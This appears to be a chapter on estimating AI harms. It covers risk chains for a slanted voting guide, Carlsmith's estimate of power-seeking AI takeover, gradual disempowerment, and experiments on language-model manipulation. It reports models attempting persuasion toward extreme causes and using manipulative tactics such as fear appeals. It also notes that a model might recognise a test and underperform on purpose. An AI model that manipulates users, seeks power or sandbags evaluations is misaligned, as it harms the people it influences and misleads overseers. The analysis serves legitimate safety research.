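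The team also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of incident reports. Someone reviewing the chance that a slanted voting guide changes an election has far less to compare it with, and might well accept a false figure.

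Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for "diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market. Gradual disempowerment is that sort of risk, and loss of autonomy is close to it. The researchers do expect the method to work for harmful manipulation, because manipulation has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Their reasoning fits the campaign group well, but it fits the accidental slant less well because there is no actor whose attempts anyone could count.

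### A chain for covert political influence

The voting-guide scenario is simple enough to work through by hand. The figures below are invented, and the ranges stand for what a cautious assessor might be willing to defend:

| Step | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign group tries it in a given year | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| It stays undetected until the vote, if it tries | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
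| It changes a close result, if undetected | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |
| All three | 0.000005 | 0.015 | 3,000 |

At the low end of the range, this happens once in 200,000 years, which is too rare to worry about. At the high end, it happens about once in 67 years, which most people would find alarming for one product and one type of scheme. If the developer had set itself a limit of 0.1% a year, or once in 1,000 years, that limit would fall inside the range. The range is so wide that the calculation is almost no use for deciding whether to release the product.

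The extremes exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because they combine all the lowest values or all the highest. If the assessor runs a simulation that treats each doubling within a range as equally likely and the three values as independent, the middle 90% of the results falls between about 1 in 37,000 and 1 in 360, a 100-fold span instead of a 3,000-fold one.

Most of that improvement depends on the errors being independent. An assessor who is too relaxed about one step may well be too relaxed about all three, and then the errors no longer cancel out. The steps themselves can also affect one another. A slanted voting guide has to reach a lot of people to change a result, and the more people it reaches, the more likely somebody is to notice the slant. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their models, which don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, even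 though easier attacks should attract more attackers.

The exercise is still worth doing because it shows how much each step contributes to the uncertainty. The last step contributes most of it. Learning the exact chance of staying undetected would shrink the span only from 3,000-fold to 500-fold, while learning the exact chance of changing a close result would shrink it to 60-fold. The developer should therefore probably spend the next month finding out how many votes a slanted guide can move, which persuasion experiments can help with, rather than refining the estimate of how many groups will try.

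A developer can also compare safeguards when the size of the risk is uncertain. If better monitoring halves the chance of staying undetected, it halves the risk from this scenario, whether the true risk is near the top or the bottom of the range. The developer only needs to assume that the monitoring doesn't change the other steps, for example by pushing campaign groups towards a cleverer method.

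### How the description changes the estimate

A panel of experts usually supplies the values for the steps. Psychologists have found that people's estimates depend on how a scenario is written as well as on what happens in it.

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though the probability of two things both happening can never be higher than the probability of either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people often make this mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 they tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations.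 The second group gave higher probabilities, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations and so made the story more coherent.

Each analyst saw only one statement, so nobody contradicted themselves. Readers of a risk assessment normally see only one version too, the detailed scenario. The essay *Burdensome Details* points out that people may correct themselves when they see both versions side by side, but that this fixes only the case they are looking at. A developer could at least ask for separate estimates of "a slanted voting guide changes the result" and of the full story with the campaign group and the careless journalists. If the full story gets the higher number, at least one estimate is wrong, because the full story cannot be more likely than one part of it.

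People also forget about what the diagram omits. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as the ignition and fuel systems and a final one for "all other problems". Some participants, including car mechanics, divided 100 imaginary breakdowns between the branches of the full tree. Others did the same with a version that lacked three major branches. They should have assigned all the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they put far too few there.

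The mechanics knew that cars have the missing parts. An assessor of AI harms has no such knowledge, so the effect could easily be worse. Modellers can add a "leak" term to a tree, which is a probability for routes that nobody has drawn. Murray and colleagues recognise its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. In the voting-guide example, suppose that all the missing routes, including the accidental slant, add 1 in 10,000 a year. The top of the range barely changes, but the bottom becomes 21 times higher, so missing routes matter most when a developer wants to report a very small number.

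In the car experiment, people also judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later explained such effects with "support theory", which holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In one study, students put the chance that a random death in the US was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, the figures added up to 73%. An assessment that lists foreign governments, domestic parties and lobbyists as separate threats may therefore produce a higher total than one that lists only "political groups", even if both are based on the same evidence.

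It is hard to tell whether a detailed scenario leads readers to overestimate or underestimate the probability of harm. A reader who judges the scenario as a whole may find it convincing and estimate 5%. The same reader could assign a modest probability to each step, multiply them and get 0.03%. Breaking the scenario into steps is a natural remedy for the conjunction fallacy, but whether it overcorrects has long been disputed.

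### Carlsmith's estimate and the dispute over long chains

The dispute centres on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report that first appeared in April 2021. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems make plans and understand what power would let them do. He calls them misaligned if they would seek power in ways that nobody intended.

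| Premise | Probability, if the previous premises hold |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
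| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He offered them because a phrase such as "significant risk" would have been harder to disagree with precisely. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

He also described three ways the method could go wrong. People may fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate too much. And the catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, which makes the product of the probabilities a lower bound.

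Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought these problems had largely determined Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so a chain of *n* steps will give about 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's six-step and three-step versions both gave about 5%, which Soares noticed lies comfortably between those two figures.

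Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Their favourite example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for the 2016 election and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 1.6% overall. According to the article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the mistake was in the last two stages. If Trump got through the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance at each remaining stage should have been well above 50%. Once he had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. The example illustrates well how to get a conditional probability wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the critics picked a forecast that had famously failed.

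For the three-step version, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly estimated all six steps and got 69%. The extra steps lowered his estimate even though he was on guard against that effect, but by much less than the 1 in 2^*n* rule would suggest. Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from real disagreement about AI, such as how hard alignment is.

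Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. Anyone estimating the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, should multiply the probabilities of the steps. Leaving steps out may hide how much has to happen. A commenter on the draft added that good forecasters often break questions up this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance that a tense situation leads to something dramatic.

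Soares suggested also writing a chain of the conditions for survival. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that survival might not need all three, in which case the multiplication is wrong.

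A fault tree shows whether a harm requires every step to occur or only one of several failures. In the voting-guide scenario, the harm requires every step, and either detection before the vote or a comfortable winning margin would prevent it, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct. Gradual disempowerment may work the other way. People could lose influence through the economy, culture or the state, and keeping it may require all three to hold up. A single chain leading to disempowerment would then understate the risk, however carefully someone estimated each step.

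In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total. He had earlier told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because in a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, much else is probably going badly too. Raising that premise alone from 40% to 80% would double the total from 5% to 10%. A developer whose safety case depends on a chain like this should expect its estimate to change about as easily, and it could help to re-estimate it with some of the steps merged.

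### Feedback loops and harms that build up

Each step in a scenario is an event that either happens or doesn't. Slow harms, like growing reliance on an assistant, involve few such events, so better estimates won't make the method fit them. An assessor can invent a threshold, such as "asks the assistant before nine in ten personal decisions", but someone at 89% is hardly better off than someone at 91%.

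The other difficulty is that effects can alter their own causes. Murray and colleagues note that event and fault trees handle this feedback poorly. Their own models use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show how the probability of each event depends on others. These arrows can't form loops either. Murray and colleagues consider a static model appropriate for one year. Over longer periods, though, a ministry that relies on AI drafts may train fewer officials to write replies, which makes it rely on AI drafts even more.

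A causal-loop diagram shows how quantities affect each other. Arrows join the quantities, each marked with a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. More reliance on AI leads to fewer trained officials (minus), and fewer trained officials lead to more reliance (minus again). A loop with an even number of minus signs, like this one, is reinforcing, so a small change tends to grow. A loop with an odd number is balancing. For example, more reliance might cause more embarrassing mistakes, which lead to stricter rules and then to less reliance.

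Whether a harm grows depends on which loops are stronger, and a short assessment may not reveal that. Suppose the ministry now delegates 10% of its decisions to the assistant. If that share grows by a tenth each year, it will be 11% next year, and if it grows by a fifth, it will be 12%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference during the one year the developer is assessing. After 12 years, the shares would be 31% and 89%. Real growth wouldn't be so smooth, and the diagram alone doesn't provide the growth rates, but the developer can learn from it that the trend matters more than the current level.

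Carlsmith expects balancing loops to help a lot. For example, an AI accident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as a few nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. Soares is doubtful, and points out that even a pandemic that cost about $10 trillion didn't seem likely to end risky virus research. Slow harms, such as loss of autonomy, are less likely than accidents to prompt this sort of correction, because they don't produce a single disaster for people to react to.

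Among the established engineering methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis comes closest to dealing with this. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops and looks for places where control or feedback is inadequate, even if no component has broken. Their example is a company's process for releasing a language model, but the same approach would suit the ministry. Voters control the government partly through letters and complaints. If the assistant both writes and summarises the letters, ministers may receive an average of what people usually say instead of what these voters think. That feedback would be inadequate even if all the software worked as designed.

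In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar thinking to the largest risks. A "decisive" risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, while an "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller harms that make one another worse. For instance, manipulation might reduce trust in the news, and economic disruption might weaken the institutions people would otherwise turn to. Society becomes less resilient until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse. Carlsmith's six premises describe a fairly decisive risk, although the fifth allows for a gradual loss of power.

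If Kasirzadeh is right, assessing each harm separately will understate the danger even when each assessment is accurate. A slanted voting guide, for example, does more damage in a country where people already distrust newspapers and election officials. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how close any society is to collapse, and the account would be hard to refute, because a society that hasn't collapsed might not have met the right shock yet. In practice, the developer of the example assistant would estimate how much the assistant weakens people's ability to notice and correct mistakes, given everything else that weakens that ability, instead of the probability that the assistant causes a collapse by itself.

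## Measuring manipulation in experiments

The biggest uncertainty in the voting-guide scenario was how many votes a slanted guide could change. Experiments can help reduce this uncertainty, but they can't measure manipulation directly, so the developer of the example assistant first has to break manipulation into countable parts.

### Attempts and effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm. "Process harm" is the attempt to get around a person's reasoning, for example by frightening them, and it counts as a harm even if it fails. "Outcome harm" occurs if the attempt works and the person ends up believing or doing something bad for them.

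The proxy for process harm is propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result.

A model can score high on either propensity or efficacy and low on the other. If the example assistant predicts disaster every time somebody mentions rent control, its propensity is high, but its efficacy may be close to zero because users stop taking it seriously.

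### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants came from websites where people do small tasks for pay. Each first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance version, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health version, they chose between two food supplements. The researchers invented all the funds and supplements.

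About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, Gemini was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). For the other half, it was given no tactics and was instructed not to deceive anyone or make up facts ("non-explicit steering").

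Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, or give up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. In the other versions, they could invest a bonus in their chosen strategy or swap it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that these consequences weren't real either.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the card readers change their minds, their odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds are twice as high with the model, or about 0.86, so about 46% of people change their minds (0.86/1.86), not 60%. The same ratio would turn 1% into 2% and 90% into 95%, so nobody can work out from the ratio alone how many people were affected.

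In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A ratio of 1 means Gemini did no better than the cards, and an asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Moved much further towards the side they already favoured | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
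| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Put money behind their choice | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini clearly changed opinions on policy and finance. In the policy experiments, 49% of the people who started on the other side switched under explicit steering, compared with 31% of those who read cards instead. Gemini had less effect on what people did with their money. About 15% of those who talked to it about a policy gave up some of their bonus, compared with 12% of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

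The odds ratio of 4.76 for finance is striking, but much of it comes from the low baseline among people who read the cards. Only 17% of them became much more committed to their preferred fund, while 47% became much more committed to their view of a policy. With an explicitly steered Gemini, the figures were 49% for finance and 56% for policy. A larger share of people therefore hardened their views in the policy experiments, even though the odds ratio there was less than a third as large. A developer who ranked the dangers by odds ratio would be ranking them partly by how well the cards worked.

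The cards were also slanted, so a ratio of 1 means "as persuasive as a one-sided leaflet", not "harmless". The study had no comparison group that received balanced information, nor one that received no information.

In the health experiment, non-explicit steering had less effect than the cards on one measure. Under this steering, 50% of participants became much more committed to the supplement they already preferred, compared with 58% of the card readers. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick rigidly to the information in its instructions. They also point out that the health cards imitated reviews by ordinary users, which may have been unusually convincing. These results don't show that health conversations are safe, because 55% of the people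 who opposed an explicitly steered Gemini still switched supplements.

The results for India differed from those for the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely to harden their views but more likely to sign up for something or pay for it. However, these comparisons combine the people who talked to Gemini with those who only read cards, and the policies and funds were also different in India. They show that people in the three countries reacted differently to the whole experiment, but not that Gemini was more or less manipulative in any of them. The differences are still a good reason not to rely only on tests with British volunteers before releasing an assistant in India.

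### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure propensity, a second AI model read Gemini's replies in the policy experiments and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or vilifying another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

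It found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Each conversation had at least five replies, so if replies were independent, 37% of conversations would contain at least one tactic even at the lower rate. The true share is probably smaller because the tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

Neither rate applies to ordinary use of the example assistant, which has no hidden goal. The closest figure is 1.9%, from simulated conversations in which Gemini was only supposed to help an artificial user make up their mind. If 1% of the assistant's 50 million weekly conversations concerned policy, and the assistant had one chance to use a tactic in each, that rate would mean 9,500 cases a week. Many of these might be innocent, because casting doubt on the user's surroundings was relatively common when Gemini was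 only supposed to help, and it is hard to distinguish from sensible advice not to trust everything in the news.

Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably persuade more people. In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of tactics, but 49% of people changed sides with it and 46% without it, too small a difference to rule out chance. Explicit steering did increase persuasion in some other cases, such as getting people to switch supplements, but nobody counted the tactics in those conversations.

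The results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had vilified a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear backfire, because Gemini may have used them on people who were already resisting.

A low rate of manipulative tactics isn't evidence of low influence. A safety case that relied on a measure of either tactics or influence would need separate evidence about the other.

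### Whether models agree to persuade people of terrible things

Propensity can also mean how readily a model obeys a person who wants to manipulate others. The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval tests this by instructing a model to talk somebody into a belief or action, from "cake is better than pie" to joining a terrorist group. It counts how often the model tries, whether or not the attempt would succeed.

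*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports results of the test for three models that were recent in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of them, including persuasion towards mass murder and torture, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35%. All three companies have since released newer models, so these rates are mainly useful for showing how much models can differ and how quickly a rate can change.

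The rate also depends on the model's settings and instructions. Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of the harmful requests when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered the rate to 75%. Google's own safety report for the same model described an outside test with about 75,000 prompts, on subjects such as extremism, in which overtly harmful responses were rare. Both results could be correct, because the tests used different prompts, but an assessor who saw only one of them could be misled.

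GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused requests involving conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI much less often, only 15–20% of the time. This finding is probably more relevant to the example assistant. A campaign group's request for a slanted voting guide is far milder than a request for help with terrorist recruitment, and a model that refuses the worst requests may well comply with it.

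### How persuasive models are when people listen

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The humans included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. On average, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 percentage points more than a non-political chat did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

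The models won largely by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with the debaters, who had also received coaching by then.

In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. AI persuasion can therefore affect what people do with real money, at least when the amount is small and the cause is good.

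When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A slanted answer in the week before an election is therefore much more dangerous than the same answer a year earlier.

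### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to spend 15 minutes discussing a subject that someone else had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

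For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, detected a small effect from covert persuasion, about a tenth the size of the effect from the open conversation.

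One reason for the gap is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade people covertly. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues had already added an economics story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page because so few people were raising the subject.

The arguments were also weak when people did encounter them. They typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for the people who never encountered an argument doubled the estimated effect, but it was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

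The covert group was also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully might change more minds, but the company would also be easier to catch.

### What the gap does to a risk estimate

Comparing the 1-point and 21-point effects directly is misleading. The 1-point effect is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never encountered the argument, while the 21-point effect applies only to people who have the conversation. Among the example assistant's 10 million users, covert persuasion would change 100,000 votes. Open persuasion would change 2.1 million votes if every user had the conversation, but 10,500 if 1 user in 200 did. The two would be equal if about 1 user in 21 did.

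An assessor therefore needs to multiply the open effect by the share of users it reaches, but must not do so with the covert effect, because that would count the same limitation twice.

The estimate for the covert case is small, but it isn't reassuring for a product this size. The central estimate of 100,000 votes could decide a close election, and the confidence interval runs from 160,000 votes in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one. But the experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, whereas someone trying to win an election would push everybody in the same direction and could gain nothing from users who already agreed. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer opinions than they do about basic income.

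The voting guide's slant is secret, as in the covert experiment, but its users have come to talk about politics, as in the open one, so neither figure fits it well. A smaller test by the same researchers is a closer match. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to give either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version moved opinions about half as far as the open conversation on basic income did, and most of that shift remained three weeks later.

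If the result carried over to candidates, which is far from certain, the guide might move about 10 points of the vote among its users. If 20,000 undecided voters used the guide, that would be 2,000 votes. The covert figure would give 200 votes and the open figure 4,200. This is still a 21-fold range, but the developer can narrow it by looking at how people use such guides.

The developer can also use its logs to check how often politics comes up. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that 0.51% were about elections or voting and that users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01%. At the same rates, the example assistant would have 255,000 conversations about elections or voting every week, and users would ask for a voting recommendation in 5,000.

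### From the experiment to the harm

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced the DeepMind study as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but warned in the same paragraph that results from a controlled lab setting do "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". The warning deserves more weight than the announcement because the experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

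Paying participants probably makes the effects look too large, because they read the replies and keep going when an ordinary user could close the window. Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, although Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this would be an odd explanation for an effect still detectable months later.

Using invented products probably exaggerates the effects as well. People have no long-standing attachment to an invented fund, so a few good arguments can easily change their choice. It would be harder to change their choice of pension or political party.

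The short exposure could hide a much larger effect. Five exchanges with an unfamiliar chatbot may not reveal much about the influence of one that has helped somebody every day for a year. Velez and colleagues provide the best evidence on this so far, and their weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time. But two months of brief remarks about one policy are a mild test, and participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion.

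Researchers also can't ethically test the worst harms on people, for example by persuading a lonely pensioner to hand over their savings or trying to recruit someone to a terrorist group. For these harms, the evidence covers only whether models will attempt manipulation, while experiments on whether they succeed deal with petitions, supplements and small bonuses. Multiplying an attempt rate for terrorism by a success rate for supplements would not produce a meaningful number.

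The AI grader is another weak point. It matched experts' labels on about 95% of clear examples, but on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged, it agreed with ordinary people only 57% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the grader and slightly below zero with ordinary people. If specialists and the public can't agree on what manipulation looks like, the 8.8% rate depends on one definition of it, and another reasonable definition could give a quite different rate.

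Efficacy experiments count all persuasion, manipulative or not, which is their most basic problem. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A participant who moved money to another fund because Gemini clearly explained the risks counts the same as one who moved it because Gemini frightened them. The researchers suggest that in the finance experiments, a conversation may simply have helped people understand the task better than cards did.

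Persuasion through information can also be harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and that false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An experiment could separate the two cases better by checking the claims, and by asking participants whether they still endorse their decision after learning how the model tried to influence them.

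### How Google reached a verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google had to turn this kind of evidence into a yes-or-no judgement before releasing Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early version of the DeepMind study, with 610 participants in the UK. Some chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards instead.

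Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures. It also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google found no statistically significant difference in efficacy between the two models, and said the results were not near its early-warning "alert thresholds". It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation. Because the critical level concerns misuse, Google based this conclusion mainly on efficacy and gave little weight to the increase in tactics.

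Kowal and colleagues objected that the study was too small to support this. On one measure of belief change, the odds ratio had more than doubled between the two models, but the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They thought the most likely explanation was that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive and that Google had too little data to confirm it. But error bars that wide are also weak evidence of an increase, so a fairer summary than either side's might be that nobody knows whether Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive.

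Suppose, for example, that 100 people who start on the other side talk to each model, and 45 change sides with the old model and 55 with the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the difference is not significant, but the data are still compatible with a very large increase. For a safety decision, the developer should set in advance how large an increase would matter, then run a study big enough to rule it out.

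Even precise comparisons with the previous model could miss a large cumulative increase in persuasiveness. If each new model is only slightly more persuasive than the last, every comparison could find "no significant difference". Google's comparison with the cards partly guards against this, because the cards can stay the same from one model to the next.

The reasoning from the experiment to the critical level is harder to check. The level refers to severe harm, while the experiment measured opinions, petitions and small donations. Google gave no figure for the alert threshold and no calculation connecting it to severe harm, so an outsider can't tell how close the result was or what result would have changed the verdict. The larger study, published four months after the report, found bigger effects relative to the cards in finance than in policy, and different reactions in India. The experiment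 behind Google's verdict could not have detected these differences because it included only British participants discussing public issues.

Newer models might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it matters just as much for persuasion. If a model held back because its instructions looked like an experiment, the developer would underestimate its efficacy, and adding more participants would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

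## Measuring loss of autonomy and gradual disempowerment

Evidence on the two slower harms, loss of autonomy and gradual disempowerment, comes mostly from observing people's conversations with chatbots and from economic and political statistics. This is because researchers cannot randomly assign a country to gradual disempowerment the way they can assign 3,000 people to use a slanted chatbot.

### A week of conversations with Claude

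*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure someone who cares about wildlife into putting the economy first. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates the person's position, and they might send it because they are short of time.

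Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, not abilities, so it differs somewhat from loss of autonomy. Under their definition, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. A user who can't choose a flat without asking a chatbot probably isn't either, as long as the advice is accurate and the flat suits them. The researchers recorded dependence separately as one of four "amplifying factors", along with vulnerability, emotional attachment, and treating the AI as an authority.

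Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values or what they did afterwards, so the study mainly measures disempowerment *potential*. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows far more than the patient, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on how the doctor behaves. Likewise, someone might ask a chatbot to write every message to their partner but send only the ones they agree with.

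To find these conversations, a small AI model first discarded those where the question hardly arises, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. The researchers protected users' privacy by reading AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

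| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases a week for the example assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs, such as the AI confirming a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 38,000 |
| Distorted value judgements, such as the user trusting only the AI on moral questions | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 24,000 |
| Distorted actions, such as the user handing over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 8,000 |

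Each severe form occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the same were true of the example assistant, each form would occur in fewer than 50,000 of its 50 million weekly conversations. The three estimates add up to about 70,000 conversations a week if none is counted twice. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which would mean roughly 167,000 a week.

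These figures count conversations, but the developer of the example assistant wants to know how many people have them. The 50,000 flagged conversations a week could come from about 7,000 users who each have one every day, or from a new user each time, which would add up to 2.6 million people in a year, a quarter of all users. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their data can't narrow this range, but the developer could do so by counting flagged conversations per account.

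### From potential to harm

The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment in conversations with moderate or severe potential. Some users reported ending relationships or filing documents because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of all conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. At the same rates, the example assistant would have about 24,000 and 9,000 such conversations a week.

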